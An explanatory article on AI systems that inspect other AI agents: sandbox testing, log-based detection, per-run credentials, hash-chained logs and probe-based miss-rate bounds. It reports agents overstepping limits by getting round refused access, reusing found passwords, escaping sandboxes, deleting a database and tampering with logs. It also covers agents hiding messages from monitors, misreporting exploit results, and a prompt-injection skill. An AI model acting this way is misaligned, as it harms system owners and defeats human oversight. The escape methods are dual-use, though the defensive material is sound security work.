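# Inspector AI: using AI to check the security of other AI systems and report unauthorised access

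## What an inspector AI is and what it inspects

An inspector AI is a program, usually a language model with access to security records, that checks the security of another AI system. It tests the controls meant to restrict the other system, monitors what that system does, investigates any resulting alerts, and tells a responsible person when someone or something has accessed data, accounts or machines without authorisation. The inspected system is most often an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a shell (the window in which programmers type commands to a computer). No standards body defines the term "inspector AI", and the products that do this work go by several other names.

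The work became urgent in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of those cases reached an outside party. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who thinks the true number is probably above 80 but gives readers no list to check.

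### One login, followed through the four jobs

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise public spending figures. The agent requests files from a government statistics server, which refuses to provide one of them. The agent then searches the web, finds a password that a programmer left on a public code page, and uses it to log in and download the file. The summary is complete and correct, so nobody who reads only the summary will notice the unauthorised access.

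The example combines two real cases. In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers set an agent to study public medical spending. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Australia's Medicare statistics portal denied some of the agent's requests, and that the agent got round the restriction and opened non-public files. It did this without a password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The password in the example comes from the second case. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff had found OpenAI agents searching the open web for exposed API keys (passcodes that let one program use another) and reusing them to pull data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. Someone had left one of the keys on an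 obscure GitHub page.

Before the agent starts work, the inspector tests its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Working inside the sandbox, the inspector acts as a badly behaved agent would. It tries to open websites that the task does not require and to use a dummy password on a dummy server. If both attempts succeed, the company learns that only the agent's own restraint would stop it from breaking into a system after being refused access. The inspector may test only the company's own controls, because trying passwords on the government's server would itself be unauthorised access. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, signals-intelligence agency and cybersecurity agency, recommends that both people and AI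 systems test such controls, with AI systems used only where a stray action could not harm anything critical.

Once the agent is running, the inspector reads its actions in the transcript (the record of the run, with its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results) and in the logs (the time-stamped records that servers and networks keep). In the example, only the order of events is suspicious, because no single step looks alarming. Servers often refuse requests, agents often search the web, and the login succeeded. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express in relation to the Medicare case that a monitoring system should treat "was denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag. An inspector with that rule raises an alert, an automatic notice of a possible security problem.

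An alert is only a suspicion. The company may have an agreement with the statistics office and have given the agent that password itself. So the inspector checks where the password came from, who owns the account, what the written task allowed and which files left the server. Security staff use "triage" for the first decision, whether to close the alert or pass it on for fuller investigation, and "incident" for a confirmed breach. The inspector then reports the times, the account, the files and the evidence to a person who can cancel the password and warn the server's owner. Reporting should count as a separate job, because a known breach can go unreported. Australia's government heard about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for about a month of that time.

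Security teams already follow a similar sequence. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident handling into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Testing is part of preparation, watching is part of detection, and investigation is part of the response. People still do most of the recovery, which means repairing the controls and deciding whether the agent may run again. Some inspectors can only report what they find, while others can also block an action or halt the agent.

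### The security tools underneath

An inspector builds on two older security checks, authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, normally through a credential such as a password, key or token. Authorisation separately determines what that identity may do. In the example, both checks worked as designed. The server authenticated the agent as the account's owner, and its rules allowed that account to read the file. The access was still unauthorised, because nobody with the right to do so had given the agent that account. An inspector that checks only whether a security control failed will miss this case. To catch it, the inspector has to compare what the agent did with the authority that people gave it.

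Least privilege is the principle that an identity should have only the access its task requires, which limits the damage when other safeguards fail. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. An agent on a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and responded by deleting a production database and its backups. By the chief executive's account, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Monitoring would have helped little, because the agent's permissions allowed the deletion.

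Intrusion detection systems look for break-ins in network traffic or on individual machines, mainly in two ways. Signature detection compares events with a library of known attack patterns, so it detects known attacks reliably but misses new ones. Anomaly detection builds a model of normal activity and flags departures from it. This lets it catch new attacks, but it raises more false alarms because plenty of unusual behaviour is harmless. A typical signature-style rule triggers an alert after three failed logins from one machine within a minute. The agent in the example logged in once with a valid password, so it would not trigger that rule. An anomaly detector might flag the login because the account had never before connected from a cloud data centre, but only if someone had recorded where the account usually connects from.

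Large organisations send their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management), software that gathers records from many systems, links related events and raises alerts. The team that reads these alerts is called the security operations centre. Much of its routine response is already automatic. A playbook sets out what to do about a given kind of alert, and software carries out the steps, such as locking an account or cutting a connection.

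This work began in 1980, when James P. Anderson outlined a set of tools to help administrators review audit trails, the records of who had logged in and which files they had opened. In 1986 Dorothy Denning, with Peter Neumann's assistance, published a model of intrusion detection on which many later systems built. A year later Fred Cohen observed that no detector can catch every intrusion. Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams, analysts at the research firm Gartner, coined the term SIEM (security information and event management) in 2005. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces US incident-response guidance from a first NIST publication in 1991 through the incident-handling guide of 2004 to its third revision in 2025. NIST now plans to adapt that guide to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover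 cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Why people are handing the work to machines

A security operations centre depends on staff having time to read, and AI agents act so fast that they have very little. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) cites a ransomware campaign in which the attacker's agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* counts about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted five days, so the agents averaged more than two actions a minute. Past activity is also hard to review. OpenAI's review of what its agents have done covers roughly 50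 petabytes of data, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and the company already uses AI to sift it.

These figures are good evidence for automating monitoring and the first review of old records, but weaker evidence for automating the reports. OpenAI found the Medicare access on 11 August and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. It later explained that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account. Reading the records faster would not have shortened that delay. People also disagree about whether AI should police AI at all.

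### Three kinds of unauthorised access

The simplest way for an outsider to gain unauthorised access to an AI system is to steal the login or API key of someone who has access. The thief can then do whatever that person's agent can do. A subtler way is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads while working, and the agent follows them as if its operator had written them. Older security tools handle stolen keys fairly well because there is an intruder, an account and a log. They handle prompt injection less well because every action comes from the legitimate agent under its own credentials.

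An outsider may also steal the model itself. A trained model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer seeing how it is used. An attacker can also steal a model without breaking in. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, lists "model extraction" among intentional AI incidents. The attacker sends a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. An inspector watches for large outgoing transfers to detect copying of the weights, but to detect extraction it has to pick out an unusual customer among many ordinary ones.

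Another case is an agent that exceeds its own authority, which is the subject of the developers' 2026 disclosures. NIST, NSA and CISA call this an "SI control incident" (the present US administration refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI). They define it by an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" against the policies, controls or security measures that its operator imposed, whether explicit or implicit. An AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as at the Medicare portal, but an agent can also exceed its authority without breaking into anything, for example by making a payment nobody approved.

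The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection, since the agencies count an attacker's hidden command as an instruction. Mitiga's co-founder regards this as a blind spot. That complaint is fair from the victim's side, because an organisation that has lost files has suffered an intrusion, whoever gave the order. The exclusion makes sense for a developer, because an agent that obeys a planted command needs a different fix from one that breaks the rules unprompted. An inspector cannot choose between these views at the outset, because the login in the server's log may look the same whether a thief, a hijacked agent or an overreaching agent made it. Telling them apart often requires the agent's transcript.

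### Who runs the inspector, and under what name

How much of an agent's transcript an inspector can see depends on who runs the inspector. A developer that inspects its own agents sees the most of their inner workings, including their instructions, tool calls and often their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). It can also pause a training run. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described a basic monitor for use during evaluations. An AI system reviews each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and pauses the run for a human if the action seems harmful. A developer knows what its agent sent to an outside server, but it usually has no view of the server itself, so it may not know what the server did in response.

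When a customer deploys an agent that a vendor hosts, the vendor keeps the transcript. The customer still holds the logs of its own accounts, cloud services and databases, which the agent did not write. Sysdig AI Defense, a commercial product for such customers, compares each action with the company's policy and then allows it, holds it for approval or blocks it. Sysdig says that for every action an agent writes in its own log, the core of the operating system records about seven processes. This early figure comes from Sysdig's own product and has not been independently checked, but it is a reason for customers to collect lower-level records as well as the agent's own log.

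An outside body can inspect AI systems without a commercial stake in the result. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security evaluations. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. The institute was running those agents itself, so it had the records, but it was also the operator of the tests that went wrong. An auditor who visits a developer is in a weaker position because they depend on what the developer agrees to show. The US agencies nevertheless want independent auditors and evaluators to assess developers' monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Arora points out that when the agents of two companies deal with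 each other, half of the activity takes place on the other company's systems, a gap that none of these arrangements closes.

The names given to these products are a poor guide to which of the four jobs each one does. "Guardian agent" is Gartner's term. In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer applies it to any AI system that watches over other AI. His example is a program that checks machine translations before anyone reads them, which has little to do with security. Microsoft adopted the name in October 2026 for controls that can cut an agent's permissions, block its operations or require human approval, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026). Microsoft treats agents as insider risks, like employees who already have access to the building. The founder of Mindgard (2026), a firm that sells security testing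 for AI, calls the current definition "too narrow" and wants guardian agents to repair weaknesses as well. That change would benefit Mindgard, whose product finds such weaknesses.

Researchers use the word "monitor", which usually refers only to watching. "Auto-review" generally means that a model, instead of the user, approves or refuses an agent's request to do something risky. An "AI analyst" takes over triage and investigation in a security operations centre. Some products do several jobs, and their names don't describe any of them. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes Project Perception as a Microsoft product that coordinates "red" agents that look for ways into a company's systems, "blue" agents that evaluate and rank what the red ones find, and "green" agents that build the missing controls.

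## The records, identities and written limits an inspector needs

An inspector that investigates after the event can rely only on existing records. For the agent in the spending example, those could be login events, network traffic, commands on the host (the machine the agent runs on), changes to cloud configuration, and the agent's transcript. The transcript is the most complete of these, but it has gaps that the other records can fill. None of these records establishes what the agent had permission to do, so somebody has to write that down separately.

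### Five kinds of record

A login event records the account, the time, the network address and whether the server accepted the credential. An accepted login proves that the caller held a valid credential but not who the caller was, as with the password the agent found. The same confusion arises inside a company when an agent works under its user's account. In *AI Agents*, a commentary from the security company Darktrace, Cunningham (2026) argues that agents develop their own patterns of behaviour, which an inspector can follow separately only if each agent has its own identity.

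Network records show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. They are most useful where no contact should exist. In June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert because something inside the research network was sweeping ports, trying one network entrance after another. But encryption usually hides the contents of a connection, and a harmless address can serve as a relay. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes how an agent packed a small web page containing a script into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service display it. The service's browser ran the script, which fetched data from other sites, and the agent then read the data from the returned image. A log of addresses and byte counts would have shown only a visit to a screenshot service and an image coming back.

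Host records list the programs that started on a machine, the files they opened and the connections they made. They can catch activity that never passed through the model. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a malicious "skill", a package of instructions and commands, for the coding agent Claude Code. Researchers at their employer, the monitoring company Datadog, reproduced the attack in a controlled test. While the software was still preparing the skill, a command inside it printed the developer's GitHub token and sent it to an address the attacker controlled. The model read the skill only after this had happened, and it refused to run it. Someone who read only the model's inputs and outputs would have seen the refusal and could have concluded that the attack had failed. Host records show what ran but not why, and they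 cover only the machine they were made on.

Cloud providers log changes to accounts, permissions, firewall rules and storage, so an inspector could see a new administrator account or a newly opened firewall there. Darktrace, Cunningham's employer, describes an intrusion in a customer's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which the attacker listed stored keys, collected more credentials, changed firewall rules and ran scripts on virtual machines. Darktrace found no traffic to a known attacker's server and could identify the intrusion only from the combination of steps. Each step alone could have been an administrator's work, because a configuration log records the change and the account that made it, but not whether anyone asked for it. In the spending example, this log would be blank because the agent only read a file.

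The transcript connects the refused request, the web search, the found password and the login. An application's own log often lacks these connections. Levine and colleagues found that such logs could record an agent's final call to another program without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. But a transcript omits commands that ran before the model received any input, as with the malicious skill, and it contains only what a remote server sent back. The model also writes the reasoning in the transcript, so an inspector should check any stated motive against what the agent did.

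All this assumes that the company knows which agents it has. Datadog found some of its own AI applications contacting model providers directly instead of through the expected gateway, so a list based on the gateway would have missed them. The list should also cover the software around each model. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests between applications and model providers. A company that had listed only its models couldn't have told which of its agents depended on the affected versions.

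Even after the records are joined, there is often a gap in the evidence. One of Datadog's alerts links two events in the same session: a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data, and sensitive output from a tool. Levine and colleagues treat that combination as a possible theft. An investigator needs a further event, such as a network request to an unauthorised address, to show that the data left the system.

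### Working out which agent acted

Attribution means tying an action to the program that took it and the person responsible for that program. Suppose forty agents share an account called svc-research on an internal package server, a store from which they download software libraries. Five seconds of its log might read:

```
09:14:02  svc-research  GET   /packages/pandas   200
09:14:05  svc-research  PUT   /notes/a17.txt     201
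09:14:07  svc-research  POST  /admin/users       403
```

The numbers at the end are the server's replies. 200 and 201 mean success, and 403 means refusal. The last line records an attempt to create an administrator account. Because the forty agents share a credential, any of them could have made the attempt, and the inspector can't tell whether one agent sent all three requests. Cancelling the credential would stop all forty. OpenAI's research agents shared a credential like this until July 2026.

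The repair is a separate, short-lived credential for every run. A program outside the sandbox creates the credential as the run begins, notes the agent, the task and the responsible person, and sets an expiry time. The package server logs the credential's number with each request, and the inspector looks up the rest:

```
09:14:02  run-7f31  spend-summary  T-118  Rao    GET   /packages/pandas  200
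09:14:05  run-7f32  table-check    T-121  Ellis  PUT   /notes/a17.txt    201
09:14:07  run-7f32  table-check    T-121  Ellis  POST  /admin/users      403
```

Run-7f32 both left the file and tried to create the administrator. Ellis is the person to call, and staff can cancel that run without stopping the other agents. If the run had passed its credential to another agent, the log would record that agent's requests under run-7f32 until the credential expired, so the inspector should also compare the address each request came from with the machine the run was using.

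Levine and colleagues recommend recording three identities for each action: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated. In the spending example, these are the analyst, the agent and the stranger whose password the agent found. This mismatch is a strong sign of a borrowed credential, even before anyone reads the transcript. It is visible only from the company's side because the government's server can identify only the account.

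Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends a distinct identity for each agent, short-lived credentials where possible, and a named person responsible for the agent's operation. Organisations should include every API key, login session and delegated permission an agent holds when estimating how much damage it could do, and should record its activity in the logs their security team already monitors. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, actions should also be attributable to a particular system or user. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

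Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC advises making it as easy as possible for outsiders, such as an organisation an agent contacts, to identify where the agent's activity comes from. For example, a company could publish the network addresses its agents use. That would have helped the statistics office identify an agent that connected directly, but not the sites contacted through the screenshot service, since those requests came from the service's own browser.

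The NCSC had already co-written the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that this guidance also calls for distinct identities, and for systems to keep checking an agent's identity while it works, not only at login. The agencies also warn that agents' opaque decision-making makes auditing harder. Separate identities show who acted but not why, so an inspector has to look for the reasons in the transcript.

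### Writing down what the agent may do

After identifying who acted, the inspector must check whether the action was allowed. Chetan Arora calls the point at which an agent exceeds its given authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary". He told The Indian Express that monitoring can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and that organisations which never specify one end up checking agents against a vague sense of good behaviour. A language model can produce a guess at an unwritten rule, but the guess may differ between runs, and whoever receives the report has no written rule to check it against.

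A limit for the spending task might read:

```
task         T-118: summarise public medical spending
owner        Rao
valid        18 June, 09:00 to 11:00
credential   run-7f31, no other
may read     stats.example.gov/public/*, web search results
may write    /work/T-118/*
if refused   do not request that address again; tell the owner
otherwise    block, and ask the owner
```

A program can check each line of the written limits against a record. Login events show which credentials the agent tried, network and server records show which addresses it contacted, and host records show where it wrote files. The agent breaks the credential limit as soon as it tries the password it found, even if the login fails, and nobody has to decide what the agent intended.

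Now suppose the server refuses `/public/2025/claims.csv`, the agent tells Rao, and a web search then turns up a copy at `/public/archive/claims.csv`. The agent requests the copy with its own credential and gets it. The rule permits this, but Arora regards a refusal followed by another way in as a red flag. The download did no harm if the statistics office had only reorganised its website, but if the office had withdrawn the file because patients were identifiable and forgotten the archived copy, the agent has obtained data the office meant to withhold. Only the office knows why the first request was refused. A stricter rule could end the task at the first refusal, but it would also stop much legitimate work, because servers often refuse requests for trivial reasons. It makes more sense to send this kind of case to a person.

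Limits also go out of date. Arora describes agents that gradually gain tools and access until they do far more than anyone approved, without any single event that would draw attention. An expiry time forces someone to review the limits. The right limit also depends on the agent's job. For instance, Levine and colleagues would mask credentials in an agent's answers to users, but let the agent pass a credential to an authorised tool when the task requires it.

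The NCSC's May 2026 guidance is that, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, organisations should settle who reviews incidents and who can stop the agent, according to New Business. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the guidance as calling an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, also advises organisations to define operational boundaries for their agents, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In's AI cybersecurity blueprint*.

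### Keeping the records trustworthy

Good records and a clear rule are of little use if the inspected system can edit the records, which some of OpenAI's agents tried to do. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* reports a suggestion from Shanti Greene, head of data science at the AI company AnswerRocket, that agents or the software coordinating them write their outputs to a plain-text file as they work. Such a file helps a programmer trace a fault, but it is weak evidence against an agent that can edit it. To make the evidence stronger, a collector outside the sandbox should copy each event as it happens into append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The inspected system should hold no credential that could alter that restriction.

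An administrator of the storage, or an intruder who becomes one, may still be able to change an entry. A hash chain makes the change visible. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length, and a good one gives an unrelated number if even one character changes. Each entry in the chain gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i)

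The sign || means "joined to". In a toy version that needs only long division, each entry is the number of files an agent downloaded, written with two digits. The new hash is the remainder after joining the entry to the previous hash and dividing by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 10.

| Entry | Files downloaded | Joined number | Stored hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
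| 1 | 12 | 1012 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 40 | 4240 | 69 | 33 |
| 3 | 15 | 6915 | 28 | 17 |

If an intruder changes the second entry from 40 files to 04, the inspector can detect the change by recalculating the entry's hash, which is now 33 where the log has 69. If the intruder also replaces the 69 with 33, the third hash should become 17, but the log still has 28. The intruder could rewrite that too and leave a consistent chain, so the inspector needs its own copy of the latest hash, kept where the intruder can't reach it. Dividing by 97 isn't secure, because false entries with the right remainder are easy to find. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

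The hash chain protects entries only once they are in it. If the program that writes the log records 4 files when the agent took 40, the chain preserves the wrong number. The chain also doesn't reveal entries deleted from the end. If someone deletes the last of three entries and its hash, the other two still check out. A separate record of the latest hash and the number of entries catches this if somebody updates it often. Writing a routine entry every minute also helps, because a gap is then easy to notice.

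### How long to keep them, and who may read them

Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that in October 2026 CERT-In advised organisations to keep security logs for at least 180 days, after agent intrusions that none of the affected organisations had noticed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the access 54 days after it happened and told the Australian agency 30 days later. An agency that kept logs for 30 days would have had no record of the access by then, and one that kept them for 90 days would have had six days to save the evidence. Even 180 days leaves little margin, since OpenAI dates one agent's use of an exposed Hugging Face token to 13 May, 155 days before CERT-In's advisory.

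Keeping transcripts that long is harder to justify, because they hold far more about people. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal details in the prompts and answers of Datadog's own agents. Transcripts are also getting longer. For Datadog's median customer, the average amount of text per request more than doubled in a year. A transcript may also contain any password the agent used, which makes a large store of transcripts worth stealing. Companies can reduce the risk by masking credentials before storage and keeping a keyed hash of each one, made with a secret that they store elsewhere. The inspector can then see that the same credential appeared in two runs without having the credential itself. A company can also let the inspector read transcripts routinely but require a person to record a reason before opening one.

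Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so logs that must allow deletion usually chain a hash of each text and store the text elsewhere. The company can then delete the text and keep its hash, and the chain can still be verified. Adding a random number to each text before hashing, and deleting that number along with the text, prevents anyone from recovering a short message by guessing.

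How long to keep transcripts should depend on what the agent can reach. The case for keeping them as long as the logs is strong for an agent with access to outside networks, because 54 days after a login the log alone would show the account and the time, but not where the password came from. The case is much weaker for an agent that only searches a staff handbook. Once an alert opens, routine deletion has to stop for that run. If an attacker hid instructions in a customer's email, the email is both personal data and the main evidence of the attack.

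## Testing whether the access controls hold

Good records let an inspector reconstruct a break-in, but a company would rather find the gap before an agent does. In the spending example, the inspector tried two forbidden actions from inside the sandbox. A full review tests every important control this way and repeats the tests whenever something changes.

### From a list of assets to a repeatable test

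Testing starts with a list of the assets that could do harm in the wrong hands, such as model weights, stored credentials, the log archive and a route to the internet. A second list covers the identities that can reach those assets. It includes service accounts as well as staff accounts and agents' credentials, because a package server, for example, may have an internet connection that no agent has. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI's models already search the company's systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections.

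The inspector then states each guarantee as a sentence that a test could prove false. "Evaluation containers are isolated" is too vague to test (a container is a walled-off space in which a program runs with its own files). "No evaluation container can reach the internet, directly or through another service" is precise enough. For the company whose forty agents share a package server, the entry might read:

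```
guarantee    G-07: no evaluation container can reach the internet,
             directly or through another service
attempt      from a test container, request a page on the canary server:
             (a) directly  (b) through the package server
pass         the canary server receives nothing, and an alert
             arrives within 5 minutes of each attempt
repeat       every hour, and after any change
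if it fails  start no new evaluations; call Ellis
```

The canary server is a machine on the internet that the company owns and uses only for these tests. If a request arrives there, a route exists, and the inspector has shown this without contacting anyone else's system.

Before making the attempt, the inspector reads the configuration, which is quick and shows which routes to try. Afterwards it has to rule out a false pass. The canary server may have received nothing because the control worked, or because the server was down. The inspector therefore sends the same request from a machine that is allowed to use the internet. If that request doesn't arrive either, the test is broken and doesn't show whether the control works.

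A passed test shows only that the controls it checked held at that moment, so the inspector records the time and the configuration version. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach attributes many accidental gaps to human error, or to several seemingly unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks. A test that runs only after firewall edits would miss a gap opened by an upgrade to the package server. Introducing a new model also counts as a change, because it may find a route that its predecessor could not.

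### Why reading the configuration is not enough

OpenAI's evaluation containers had no direct internet access in July 2026. They could reach an internal package server, which did have access so that it could download software:

```
container  --X-->  internet
container  ----->  package server  ----->  internet
```

An inspector that read only the containers' settings would have passed them. The agents exploited flaws in the package server and made it send requests on their behalf. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes the general flaw in allowlists, which are lists of the destinations a program may contact. If the program can take over a listed service, it can also reach whatever that service can reach. GitLab sells software-development tools, but the point doesn't depend on its products.

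A better review treats every service an agent can contact as if the agent controlled it, and checks what that service can reach in turn. G-07 fails this review if the package server has an internet connection. The company could fix this by loading the approved packages in advance and cutting the connection. Many harmless arrangements would also fail, since most useful services connect to something. A company that wants to keep such a connection needs evidence that the service won't pass on an agent's requests, which requires someone to try sending requests through it.

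Trying to get past the access controls also has limits, because each attempt checks only one route and G-07 covers every route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox before agents got out by chaining previously unknown flaws. The company had also blocked one route through the package server on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found another by 8 July. A retest of the blocked route would have passed even though the new one was open.

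Sometimes the fault is in the settings. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that on 20 September a model got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A careful review of the settings might have found the error without a test attack.

### Agents as attackers

A fixed probe repeats an attack somebody has already thought of. Companies look for new attacks with a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation with permission. OpenAI's technical report recommends that organisations continuously use AI agents for this, instructing them to break the most important guarantees.

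OpenAI had only part of such a system when it published that advice on 26 August. It had used its own models to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and its existing red-team processes were producing first assessments. The rest was unfinished, although the report lists it under "Changes made". OpenAI was developing the tools for regular automated testing and working towards continuous red teaming by agents. It was also adding "deception-based tripwires" (decoys that no legitimate task should touch) and "automated probers" (programs that regularly test whether controls work).

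The main results came in October. After the September escape, OpenAI paused frontier training and gave teams of agents three goals: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with an agent in another sandbox. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure and used hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The agents had the infrastructure's source code and notes on possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken over its host machine. These tests checked the outer network barrier separately, because a strong sandbox can hide weaknesses in the barrier behind it.

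OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which is a much weaker claim than G-07. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some services connected for metrics, logging and authentication, and that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, which gave them limited forms of internet access. The containment failed under the strict wording of G-07, and the design flaw was the same as in July. The agents also escaped from virtual machines, which are software-simulated computers meant to separate an agent from the real computer. OpenAI says it patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

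OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and reserved computing power for continuous red teaming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes this red teaming as ongoing. The red teaming also forms part of OpenAI's "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. For the next round of tests, OpenAI plans to have researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, use OpenAI's models to attack its defences, according to its announcement of 2 November. The tripwires and probers are harder to trace, and Tom's Hardware's account of the October tests mentions neither.

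These findings come from the company that owns the controls, but a company trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to report flaws in almost every connected service. The agents' claims need checking as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a project in which agents attacked the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of those attacks had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Anyone who trusted those 20 reports would have repaired the wrong flaw and left the other open. OpenAI then added an independent check of which flaw each attack used.

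An inspector should also test repairs. Daybreak Red Team, an OpenAI product for testing web applications, can retry an attack once a patch is ready, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). The inspector should then rerun every other probe for the same guarantee, because the patch may have introduced another vulnerability.

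Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The October tests give some support to that view, since OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet. If the red team's agents are weaker than the agent under containment, their failure to escape proves little. The company therefore also needs to know how often its detectors would notice an escape.

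### Measuring the detector with planted events

A tripwire might be the password to an unused account, left in a file. Any attempt to log in with it is suspicious, so false alarms are rare. But if nobody triggers the tripwire, the company can't tell whether there was no intrusion or an intruder took another path, so tripwires alone can't show how many intrusions a detector misses.

Probes can measure how often the detector misses unauthorised attempts, because the inspector knows how many probes it planted. Each probe shows whether the control blocked the action and whether the detector raised an alert. A blocked attempt with no alert still counts as a miss, because an agent that nobody notices can keep trying.

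Suppose the detector catches all of n planted events. Its miss rate is probably low, but how low depends on n. If the true miss rate is p and the events are independent, the chance of catching every one is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

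| Probes, none missed | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few to use |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

300 probes without a miss support a bound of 1%. One miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the inspector would then need roughly 475 probes in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

The first row applies to a test that OpenAI ran on its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a good result, but a system with almost any miss rate could catch one incident.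 OpenAI also chose an incident it already understood in detail.

Probes can easily fail to be independent. If an inspector plants 30 different events and runs each one ten times, a detector that follows fixed rules will give the same result all ten times. The inspector then has 30 useful results instead of 300, and the bound is 10%. Changing the account, time, tool and wording between probes helps if those changes could affect whether the detector catches the event.

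The bound covers only the kinds of event planted, in the proportions planted. If 100 of the 300 probes are forbidden web requests, 100 are logins with a found password and 100 are large downloads, the bound for each kind alone is 3%. The bound doesn't cover an agent hiding messages in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because none of the probes did this. Red-team agents can supply new kinds of event for the prober to repeat.

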